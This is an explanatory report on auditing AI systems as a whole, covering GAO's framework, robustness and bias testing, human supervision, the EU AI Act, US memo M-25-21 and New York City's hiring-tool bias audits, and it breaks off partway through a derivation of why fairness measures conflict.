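# Assessing AI systems as a whole: robustness, bias and human supervision

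## What a system-level assessment covers

A system-level assessment tests an AI system as a whole, in the setting where an organisation uses it. Component testing examines each part separately, such as a model, a database, a rule or a piece of hardware. A system-level assessment examines whether the system works under real conditions, which people it treats worse than others, and who supervises it and can stop it. The term and its five main practices come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and published a framework for auditing AI in 2021. Laws elsewhere, including the European Union's AI Act, have similar requirements.

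An invented example shows why the parts of a system and the whole need separate tests. A tool ranks job applicants for a recruiter. A parser turns each CV into a table of fields, and a model scores the table. A rule then removes anyone with an employment gap of more than a year, and a screen shows the recruiter the remaining applicants who scored above a set threshold, highest first. The developer tests the model on people hired in earlier years, and it does well, usually giving the higher score to whichever of two people turned out to be better at the job. It also seems even-handed, since 50 out of 100 men and 45 out of 100 women score high enough for an interview.

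If the rule then removes 5 of those 50 men and 15 of those 45 women, because more of the women took time out to raise children, the recruiter sees 45 men and 30 women. The women's selection rate (the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome) was nine-tenths of the men's when the developer tested the model, but it is two-thirds in the system the employer runs. Testing the model alone could not have revealed this drop, because the rule caused it. The parser can also exclude good applicants. If it cannot read a two-column CV, it leaves the dates blank, and the rule treats the blank as a gap. The recruiter could correct either fault if she saw it, but her screen shows only the people who got through.

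### How GAO built its framework

GAO published *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) on 30 June of that year, after about sixteen months of work. It held 34 interviews, including some with officials from 15 federal agencies, departments and inspectors general, and reviewed 68 publications. In September 2020 it also held a two-day forum with 23 experts from 20 organisations. GAO included a practice in the framework only if at least two independent sources had stressed its importance. It then asked the forum's participants to validate the draft and incorporated their comments.

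This procedure records what informed people considered good practice in 2020. It provides no evidence that following the practices makes an agency's results fairer or safer, and the outside validators were the same people whose views had gone into the draft. GAO set no exact evaluation criteria or acceptable performance level, because those depend on the use, and it warned that not every practice fits every system. Taka Ariga, then GAO's chief data scientist, told FedScoop that he did not want oversight to become a compliance function, but a framework made of questions and document lists plainly runs that risk.

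Since publishing its AI Accountability Framework, GAO has used it to assess the Department of Homeland Security. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) lists the framework among the documents that govern the office's own use of AI. In the strategy, GAO also promises to meet the standards it sets for the agencies it audits.

The framework holds 31 practices under four principles. Governance covers goals, roles and risk management. Data covers where the data came from and how reliable they are. Performance concerns whether results match the program's objectives, and monitoring concerns whether they still do so as conditions change. Only the performance principle distinguishes a component level, where an auditor determines whether each part meets its own objective, from a system level, where the auditor determines whether the parts work well together. An AI system is often a collection of several models,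 as Ariga pointed out to AFCEA, a military communications association, so the auditor cannot conclude that the system works well just because each model has passed.

GAO has practices for documentation, metrics and assessment at both the component and system levels. It has separate practices for bias and human supervision only at the system level, although it also wants component metrics to cover bias. In the hiring example, the developer's comparison of men and women would count as good component work.

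### The five practices

The table summarizes the questions GAO gives auditors to ask, the documents to collect and the points to check for each practice. Every practice also includes interviews, mostly with developers and program managers. For bias, GAO adds lawyers, social scientists and civil liberties advocates, and for supervision, it adds the designers of the user interface and people who tried it out.

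| Practice | The auditor asks | The auditor collects | The auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Documentation | How fully has the organisation recorded its test methods, results, limitations and corrections? | Records of performance tests, metrics and methods | Whether the records define the metrics clearly and show the tests that came before deployment |
| 3.6 Metrics | Which measures did the organisation choose, why, and who is responsible for them? | Performance plans and system specifications | Whether the measures fit the system's goals, its constraints and this particular use |
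| 3.7 Assessment | Which tests looked for errors and limits, who ran them, and can affected people test the system too? | Test methods and test data | Whether the tests suffice to establish performance and robustness and to detect unwanted bias |
| 3.8 Bias | Does the system perform differently for different groups, and what did the organisation do about it? | Outcomes, records of remedies, relevant laws and standards | Whether results differ by group and whether the remedies worked |
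| 3.9 Human supervision | What degree of human involvement did the organisation choose, and does it follow its own procedures? | Procedures, workload assessments, test plans, intermediate results, descriptions of user experience | Whether the supervisor gets accurate and interpretable information, and whether tests covered the intended uses |

The choice of metric determines what counts as success. An employer could judge the hiring tool by how often it agrees with past recruiters, or by how well the people it recommends are doing a year later. Measuring agreement with past recruiters rewards the tool for repeating their mistakes. The documentation should therefore justify the choice of metric and name a responsible person. A metric must also be precise, consistent and reproducible, so that someone outside the organisation can repeat the measurement and get the same result.

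Practice 3.7 covers robustness, which is how well a system keeps performing when inputs are new, unusual or hostile. GAO wants repeated tests of the whole system under a wide range of operating conditions, including data unlike any it has processed before and deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. For the hiring tool, these tests would include CVs with odd layouts, from other countries, or with hidden text that an applicant has added to raise the score. Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, gives a simpler example in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* of January 2020. A warehouse robot has to avoid people, but if everyone it encounters in testing wears a white lab coat, it may learn to avoid lab coats rather than people.

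The PDPC adds that no model can be perfectly robust, since nobody can foresee every change to the input. One expert at GAO's forum doubted that existing test methods could support strong requirements for robustness. GAO suggests that organisations in that position may rely less on the AI, re-engineer it, or put it under a high level of human supervision. Supervision relies on people to catch the errors that tests miss, so it is sound advice only if they can do so.

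In this report, bias means a systematic difference in errors or outcomes between groups of people, whether or not the difference is unjust. A system can have good overall accuracy while its errors fall mostly on one group, so GAO suggests measuring accuracy for each group separately. This requires knowing which group each person belongs to, but participants in the forum described organisations that prefer not to collect data on race or sex because the knowledge could expose them to discrimination claims. Without data on sex, an employer cannot measure its system's accuracy for men and women separately, even if it sincerely opposes sex discrimination.

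The PDPC describes how pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants through games, tests for bias at two points. Before deployment, each model must satisfy the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most-selected group's is a warning sign of discrimination. If a model selects 50 of 100 men, it must select at least 40 of 100 women. After deployment, pymetrics tests the decisions again on real applicants. The PDPC describes the procedure but reports no results, so the case illustrates the practice without showing that it works. The invented tool would pass the first test, with a ratio of 0.9 for the model, and fail the second, with a ratio of 0.67 for the system.

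Practice 3.9 includes two less familiar items. The first is the workload assessment, which records how work is divided between the people and the system. A recruiter with two hours for 400 ranked applicants has 18 seconds for each, which is too short for a review even with a written procedure. The second is that the supervisor should receive accurate information that she can interpret. A recruiter who sees only a score of 71 has no basis for disputing it, but if she also saw that the parser had found no employment dates, she would know to check the CV.

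### In, on and out of the loop

How much human supervision a system needs depends on its purpose and the possible consequences of an error. GAO cites effects on civil rights and liberties as a reason for more supervision. It describes the options using three terms from the Singapore framework.

With a human in the loop, the AI only makes recommendations, and nothing happens until a person acts. GAO's examples are hospital tools that suggest treatments for cancer, sepsis or stroke while the clinician decides. With a human on the loop (the PDPC also says "over"), the system runs by itself, and a person monitors it and can take control. GAO and the PDPC both use the example of satellite navigation, where the device plans the route and the driver can change its settings on the way if the road is congested. With the human out of the loop, the system has full control and nobody can override it.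 GAO's example is Mayhem, a program that finds flaws in software and writes the patches itself. It won a 2016 hacking contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

The PDPC offers a matrix for deciding how much human involvement an AI system needs, with the probability of harm on one axis and its severity on the other. An online shop can recommend food products without human involvement, because a bad suggestion does little harm and the customer still decides whether to buy. A hospital needs to be more careful, because a wrong diagnosis can do serious harm. The PDPC also lists factors outside the matrix, such as whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. Human review is not feasible at Grab, a ride-hailing company that allocates more than 5,000 trips a minute, and a poor match seldom hurts anybody.

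Feasibility can conflict with severity, because a system may be dangerous enough to need a human supervisor but too fast for one to follow. For safety-critical systems, the PDPC recommends that a person be able to take control or, where that is impossible, that the system be able to shut down safely.

The three positions apply better to individual decisions than to whole products. Suade Labs, which sells regulatory software to banks, keeps experts in the loop when they interpret its output and on the loop when they tune the model. In the hiring example, the recruiter is in the loop for the applicants on her screen but out of it for those the rule removed, regardless of the employer's written policy.

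Human supervision is harder to arrange for AI agents, which take a series of actions, such as running code or making payments, with little step-by-step instruction. Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, distinguishes four degrees of human involvement in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from a person who approves every action to one who observes and may audit the actions later. IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, and recommends human approval at chosen checkpoints, such as irreversible actions, together with regular audits of the oversight itself. Those audits can examine how often supervisors override the agent and how long they take to respond.

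An override is a supervisor's decision to reject or change what the system recommended or did. It can correct an error or introduce one, because people can trust machines too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. IMDA, quoted in Computer Weekly, links it to past success, saying that people "over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably in the past". Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. If a recruiter never overrides the ranking, the tool may be excellent or she may have stopped checking it, and an assessor cannot tell which from the override rate alone.

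### From records to someone who answers

All five practices are meant to serve accountability, which means that an identifiable party must explain a result and can face consequences for it. Explaining a result depends on traceability, which means having records good enough to reconstruct how the result came about and who decided what. GAO places traceability under monitoring, where practice 4.3 calls for a record of monitoring results and every corrective action. The PDPC wants documentation of decisions and of the data and processes behind them. For a self-driving car, it suggests a recorder that logs when the system takes control, has a fault or prompts the driver to take over.

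Suppose a woman complains after the hiring tool removes her application. The log should show that the gap rule removed it and which version of the tool was running that day. A change log should show who added the rule, who reviewed it and why. One participant in GAO's forum said that such a history can go back a decade, and that an auditor without it will struggle to find the problem. The metrics and test results should show whether anyone compared results for men and women after the rule was applied. The supervision procedures should name the person with the authority to restore her application or switch the rule off. GAO staff told AFCEA that someone must be responsible for stopping a model that is no longer appropriate. With these records, a regulator or a court can question a named person at the employer and order a remedy.

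Each of these safeguards can fail. An employer that bought the tool may have no right to see the vendor's tests, so the forum's participants wanted contracts to guarantee access. The named supervisor may lack the time or information to supervise. Complaints may remain unresolved for years: one participant's organisation took five years to resolve disputes, and another's had a seven-year backlog of appeals. Even a complete file does not compel anybody to act on it. Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits do not guarantee accountability, because other people still have to understand and use the information that audits produce.

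Evidence on whether the chain works therefore has to come from several sources. GAO sorts audit evidence into testimony, documents and physical evidence. Auditors get physical evidence by direct inspection, for example by watching a recruiter use the tool. Compliance reviews rest mostly on documents and interviews, and can establish that metrics, procedures and named supervisors exist. Tests before deployment show how a system behaves under conditions its testers anticipated, while audits of deployed systems measure what happened to real people. Experiments on supervisors and logs of their work help show whether anyone catches the system's errors. Case histories of failed systems show whether anyone was held accountable for the errors.

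## What the rules require and how far organisations comply

GAO wrote its framework for auditors and it is not legally binding, but three other sets of rules make similar practices compulsory. The European Union's AI Act covers systems that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. White House memo M-25-21 covers federal agencies that rely on AI for important decisions. New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers who use automated tools to hire or promote people.

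A compliance review can confirm that a test report, a log or a named supervisor exists, but not that the test would have caught a fault or that the supervisor would notice one, so an organisation can comply fully with procedures that do not work.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US memo M-25-21, high-impact AI | New York City Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Full compliance due April 2026 | Since July 2023 |
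| Robustness | An "appropriate level", with declared accuracy metrics | Tests before deployment, then monitoring | No requirement |
| Bias | Checks of the data, limits on feedback loops | Impact assessment, monitoring for adverse effects | Yearly audit by sex, race and ethnicity |
| Supervision | People able to understand, override and stop the system | Trained operators, human intervention, appeals | No requirement |
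| Records | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Documented assessments, public summary of waivers | Published summary of the audit |
| Who checks first | Usually the provider itself | The agency itself | An auditor the employer or vendor hires |

### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and medical devices. Annex III covers sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. The hypothetical hiring tool would be high-risk under Annex III. Its vendor would be the provider and the employer would be the deployer.

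Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. This applies to the whole system as well as the model, so it would cover a parser that cannot read two-column CVs. The article also requires protection against inputs designed to make a model err, such as hidden text in a CV. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased results become the data for later decisions. A hiring tool that retrained itself only on the people it had let through would create such a loop.

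Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no threshold for robustness and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. A reviewer can easily confirm that a provider has declared an accuracy figure, but has little basis for judging whether the figure is good enough.

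Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, so that the provider and deployer can identify risks and monitor its operation. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. A hiring tool's log must support monitoring, but the article does not expressly require it to show which recruiter saw an application or whether she overrode the tool's score.

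The Act divides human supervision between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must deliver a system that people can supervise effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

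Under Article 26, the deployer must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to supervise the system. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and must tell applicants if it is using one to help decide about them. Deployers may organise their own resources, and the article sets no minimum time for a review.

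That freedom matters to the recruiter who has 18 seconds for each applicant. Her employer sets her workload, and the vendor can do little about it except put a warning in the instructions. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. It also discusses how hard the awareness requirement will be to enforce. A recruiter can pass a test on automation bias and still approve the ranking because she has no time to check it.

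Organisations can easily produce weak evidence of supervision. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), teams point to an organisation chart and assume that it is enough. The IAPP recommends naming the reviewer, the decisions she can make, when she must intervene and whom she should turn to, and recording what happens when the system behaves abnormally. These details make a procedure checkable, but even a complete file cannot show how many errors the reviewer misses. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the resulting dilemma for regulators, who can use checklists, which are cheap but may miss ineffective supervision, or experiments on actual supervisors, which cost more and apply only to the setting tested.

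Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, how people will oversee the system and how complaints will be handled, and they must notify the authorities of the results. This is the closest the Act comes to a system-level assessment, because it starts from the deployer's own process. But it applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, so an ordinary private employer with a hiring tool does not have to do it.

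The Act requires deployers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is short compared with the five years that one organisation at GAO's forum needed to resolve disputes. An employer that deletes its logs after six months might be unable to explain a rejection by the time a court asks about it.

### The delay of 2026

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They would have taken effect on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the Official Journal published the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Legislators did this mainly because the technical standards that would help companies comply and the national authorities that would supervise them were both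 late. The new regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 15 and 26.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The exemption covers the type and model, so a vendor that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can sell the same design to a new customer in 2029 without meeting those rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives vendors a reason to leave old designs alone. It could discourage them from rebuilding a faulty parser if regulators would consider that a significant change.

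The regulation also made it easier to look for bias. Under EU data protection law, an organisation generally needs a specific legal basis to process data on ethnic origin, health, religion and some other matters. The original Act gave providers of high-risk systems such a basis when they needed the data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. The article already applies, so a provider can use such data to test for bias before the high-risk duties begin.

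An organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must protect the sensitive data, restrict access, keep other parties from seeing them, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. Sex is not one of the special categories, so the employer could already compare men and women. To compare applicants by ethnic origin, it would need a legal basis such as Article 4a.

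This removes a legal obstacle for organisations that want to measure bias, but does little to make unwilling organisations do so. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias in their data. Article 4a expressly creates no such obligation for deployers, although, according to the regulation's recitals, their actions can cause bias too. An employer could cause bias by adding the gap rule to a hiring tool it had bought.

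Another change weakens a general duty on training. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The Act still separately requires supervisors of high-risk systems to be competent, but regulators cannot enforce this before December 2027. Until then, there can be no record of compliance under the Act with its main rules on robustness and supervision.

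### US federal agencies and their suppliers

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued M-25-21, a memo that sets minimum practices for US federal agencies' use of high-impact AI. The deadline for agencies to comply has passed. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect its expected use and write an impact assessment that covers, among other things, civil rights and privacy. During use, the agency must monitor the system for worsening performance and adverse effects, train its operators, and provide human oversight and intervention. It must also seek feedback from users and the public and, where appropriate, offer people a way to appeal.

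Agencies had a year to put these practices in place and document them. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet them, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. To grant one, the officer must conclude in writing that following a practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency reports its waivers to OMB and publishes a summary of them.

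This arrangement makes each agency the first judge of its own compliance. The agency decides which systems are high-impact, and its own officer decides which practices to waive. Outsiders can count the waivers in the public summaries, but a low count could mean that the agency tested everything carefully, that it accepted weak tests, or that it classified few systems as high-impact.

A GAO review published in February 2024, before the memo existed, shows what an outside check can add. GAO compared one AI system at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) with 11 practices from its framework. The system detects personal information in reports about cyber threats so that the department can avoid sharing it. DHS had fully implemented four of the practices and partly implemented five. It had not implemented the other two, which were documenting where the data used to develop the system came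 from and assessing the reliability of those data.

GAO also found an error in the department's public inventory of AI uses. The inventory listed two uses in cybersecurity, but officials told GAO that one of them was not AI. This is a small sample, but it suggests caution about figures that agencies compile themselves. The score of four out of 11 describes only the management of one system, and GAO did not measure how much personal information the system missed.

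Agencies often buy AI from companies, which makes some of the practices harder to follow. If an agency has no access to a vendor's model, code or data, M-25-21 requires it to test in other ways, such as querying the system and observing its output, or giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. The agency can learn a good deal from querying the system if it chooses realistic cases. If the vendor runs the test, the agency also has to trust the vendor to report it properly.

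GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 purchases at four agencies: DHS, the Department of Defense, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. Auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. They chose the cases for variety, so the findings do not generalise to all federal purchases.

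Some of the agencies set out to buy AI, but in other cases vendors introduced it without the agency having specific requirements for it. An agency that has never stated what a system must do has no standard to test it against. Officials also described buying AI as a service, where the vendor supplies capabilities and outputs on an ongoing basis and the agency may have no copy of the system to examine. The agency's right to use the vendor's intellectual property depends on the licence, and its rights to data can depend on who paid for the development. An agency therefore needs to settle its access to test results and data when it negotiates the contract.

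GAO found that none of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, including useful contract terms on testing and data rights. OMB had told agencies to share such knowledge through an online repository. Officials at all four said they were not prepared to do so because their own policies did not require them to collect it. GAO recommended that each agency change its policy, and all four agreed. Shared contract terms would help an official who has never bought AI before. However, GAO's finding is about how the agencies manage knowledge, and it does not establish that the 13 systems were badly tested.

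### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) has produced much more public evidence because employers must publish audit results. An employer that uses a covered tool must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithmic products.

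The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, and reports each group's impact ratio, which is its rate divided by that of the most-selected group. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, though a rejected applicant could still use the result to help bring a discrimination claim.

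In the hiring example, the auditor might report how many men and women scored above the median. But the employer interviews people who score above a threshold it chose, after the gap rule has removed some applicants. An audit of the scoring model could comply fully with the law without covering either the threshold or the gap rule.

Employers also make the initial decision about whether the law covers them. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people had reached. An employer can therefore argue that it needs no audit because its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several. If those recruiters in fact follow the score almost every time,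 nominal human supervision has let the employer avoid the only bias test that the city requires.

Compliance is hard to measure because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer uses a tool that the law covers. Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers describe the roughly 95 per cent of employers without an audit report as a case of "null compliance", because a missing audit may mean a violation, a tool that the law does not cover, or no tool at all.

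*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) then looked at what the published audits contained. Its six researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and ended up with 116 audits in 44 reports. Two of them work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

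Many of the audits were poor evidence about the employer that posted them. The law allows an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue's tools that seemed to contain results from the same analyses. Pooling helps small employers, which may have too few applicants for useful statistics, but it hides differences between employers, who may set different thresholds for the same score.

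Where historical data are insufficient, auditors may use test data instead, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. Some of these tests could not have detected bias, and their results can look reassuring without showing how the tool treats real people. One audit generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

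Missing data were a wider problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those applicants out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues estimated that 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to whichever group was under examination, an assumption they considered unrealistic. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix as the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent. Both figures are estimates of what is possible given the missing data, and they do not establish that the tools discriminated.

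Of the audits, 53 per cent reported at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. Under the law's definition, no ratio can exceed 1, but 54 per cent of the audits included one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Few of these problems came from breaking the law. Auditors could legally pool data, use test data and leave out applicants of unknown race. There were clearer signs of non-compliance with the law's other requirements. In 86 per cent of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose. They found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using their tools, but others may have skipped the yearly audit.

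### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called that enforcement "ineffective" after an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline about automated hiring tools were misrouted and never reached the department.

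The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Nobody has tested all 17 findings in court, and one company may account for several of them. Even so, the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases, so the low number of violations the department reported reflects its review more than the employers' compliance.

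The complaint system would have uncovered few violations even if every call had been directed correctly. A rejected applicant rarely knows how a tool scored her, and she cannot see how it scored anyone else. She may notice that an employer has posted no audit, but she cannot tell whether the law required one.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to train staff, write procedures for handling complaints and, where appropriate, interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations would be the most useful change, because an inspector who watches a recruiter use the ranking can judge whether the law covers the tool. Employers that break the law risk penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but as of mid-2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

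Other developments in 2026 have not closed these gaps. A New York City Council local law requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees in hiring and in their daily work. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes another state audit, which criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. A longer list is progress, but it still depends on each agency to recognise and declare the AI tools it uses.

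Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI and prohibited its discriminatory use in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Illinois therefore regulates outcomes as well as procedure, while New York City regulates only the production of an audit. The Illinois rule can apply to an employer that has completed all the required paperwork, though someone still has to obtain evidence of discrimination.

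### Independent auditors and what they can see

Each of these rules depends on who does the checking. New York City's rules exclude auditors who helped build, sell or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. The client can still choose and pay the auditor. Critics fear that auditors who want repeat business will avoid reporting problems, or that companies will use a weak audit to reassure the public, a practice known as audit washing. An auditor can also try several datasets or models and present the one with the best ratios, much as a researcher can run many statistical tests and publish only the favourable one.

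Some of the published reports support these worries. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" various standards, even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. In an earlier study that they cite, auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed and feared that the law's vague terms would let bad actors pick convenient results.

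There are reasonable arguments for letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. Financial auditing works the same way, and few governments could afford to audit every hiring tool themselves. A paid auditor's contract can give it access to confidential data that an outside researcher would probably never see. More than half of New York's published audits also contained a ratio below 0.8, which would be odd if auditors were simply protecting their clients.

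That last argument is weaker than it looks. A low ratio breaks no rule under Local Law 144, so an auditor could report one without putting the client in breach, and employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not cover them. The comparison with financial auditing is also flawed, since financial auditors work to detailed standards and can face sanctions for bad work, while New York's auditors had wide discretion over the data and even the comparison group. On this evidence, fixed criteria and access to the employer's own data would probably improve the audits more than a ban on client payment, because an auditor paid by the city would learn just as little from random scores.

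The AI Act relies even more on self-assessment. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system. Independent certification bodies have a role in only one Annex III area, biometrics. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gives the Commission's AI Office stronger powers over some systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can order the company to provide access and explanations, and it can appoint independent auditors to help. Having the regulator choose the auditors removes the most obvious conflict of interest. A national authority, rather than the office, would normally oversee a hiring tool that a small vendor builds on another company's model.

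Privacy rules can hinder independent checks. The European Union made internal bias tests easier with Article 4a, which lets an organisation use sensitive data to find bias, but only if no other party gets access to the data. This condition protects applicants, but if read strictly, it would also stop an outside auditor from recalculating the results by ethnic origin. The auditor would then have to rely on the company's own totals.

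The law firm DLA Piper advises New York employers to consider having outside lawyers review their existing bias audits under legal confidentiality (a "privileged review"). The employer can then look for faults without creating a document that a claimant could easily obtain. This may lead to more corrections than a public audit that everyone has an incentive to keep bland, but applicants and regulators may never see the most candid assessment of the tool.

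## The mathematics of measuring bias across a whole system

An auditor with full access to an employer's data still has to decide what to calculate. New York's law requires only impact ratios, but researchers have proposed many other measures of bias, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another. Some measures conflict mathematically, and better engineering can reduce the conflict but seldom remove it.

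### The measures

Suppose 600 people from group A and 600 from group B apply for the same kind of job. A tool selects some of them, and the employer somehow learns which applicants could have done the job, including those it turned away.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, selected | 240 | 120 |
| Capable, rejected | 60 | 30 |
| Not capable, selected | 60 | 30 |
| Not capable, rejected | 240 | 420 |
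| All applicants | 600 | 600 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the trait in question, here the ability to do the job. It is 50 per cent in group A and 25 per cent in group B. The selection rates are also 50 and 25 per cent (300 and 150 of 600), so group B's impact ratio is 0.5, far below four-fifths.

Three other measures compare the tool's selections with who actually has the trait. Predictive value is the share of selected people who have the trait, and it is 80 per cent in both groups (240 of 300 and 120 of 150). The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of people with the trait whom the tool rejects, and it is 20 per cent in both. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the tool selects, and it is 20 per cent in group A (60 of 300) but 6.7 per cent in group B (30 of 450).

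The employer could defend this tool on the grounds that capable applicants have the same chance of an interview in both groups. A critic could reply that group B gets half as many interviews, and that an applicant who cannot do the job is three times as likely to get one if she belongs to group A. In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant. If the same counts came from a court's tool for predicting crime, a false positive would mean that the court treats a harmless person as dangerous, and group A would be the one with reason to complain.

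The impact ratio is the easiest of these measures to calculate because it doesn't require knowing who could do the job. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a biased tool from an accurate one. A perfect tool would select exactly the 300 capable people in group A and the 150 in group B, and its impact ratio would still be 0.5.

The legal standing of the four-fifths rule is also weakening in the United States. The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. According to the law firm NT Lakis, a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 found the guidelines' framework inconsistent with the main federal law on job discrimination, and federal personnel rules dropped the guidelines from 31 July. The National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) also planned to rescind its own interpretive rules on the guidelines, with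 final action projected for November 2026. Without the guidelines, the ratio would remain a usable statistic, but an assessor would have to justify the 0.8 threshold on other grounds.

### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures concerned COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally predictive for both groups. Both sets of figures were correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when base rates differ between groups, a score that is equally predictive for each must have unequal error rates.

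Her result follows from counting. Take N people with base rate p, predictive value PPV, false negative rate FNR and false positive rate FPR. The tool correctly selects (1 − FNR) × p × N of them. For each correct selection it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which at a predictive value of 0.8 means one wrong selection for every four correct ones. Dividing the wrong selections by the (1 − p) × N people who lack the trait gives the false positive rate:

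FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

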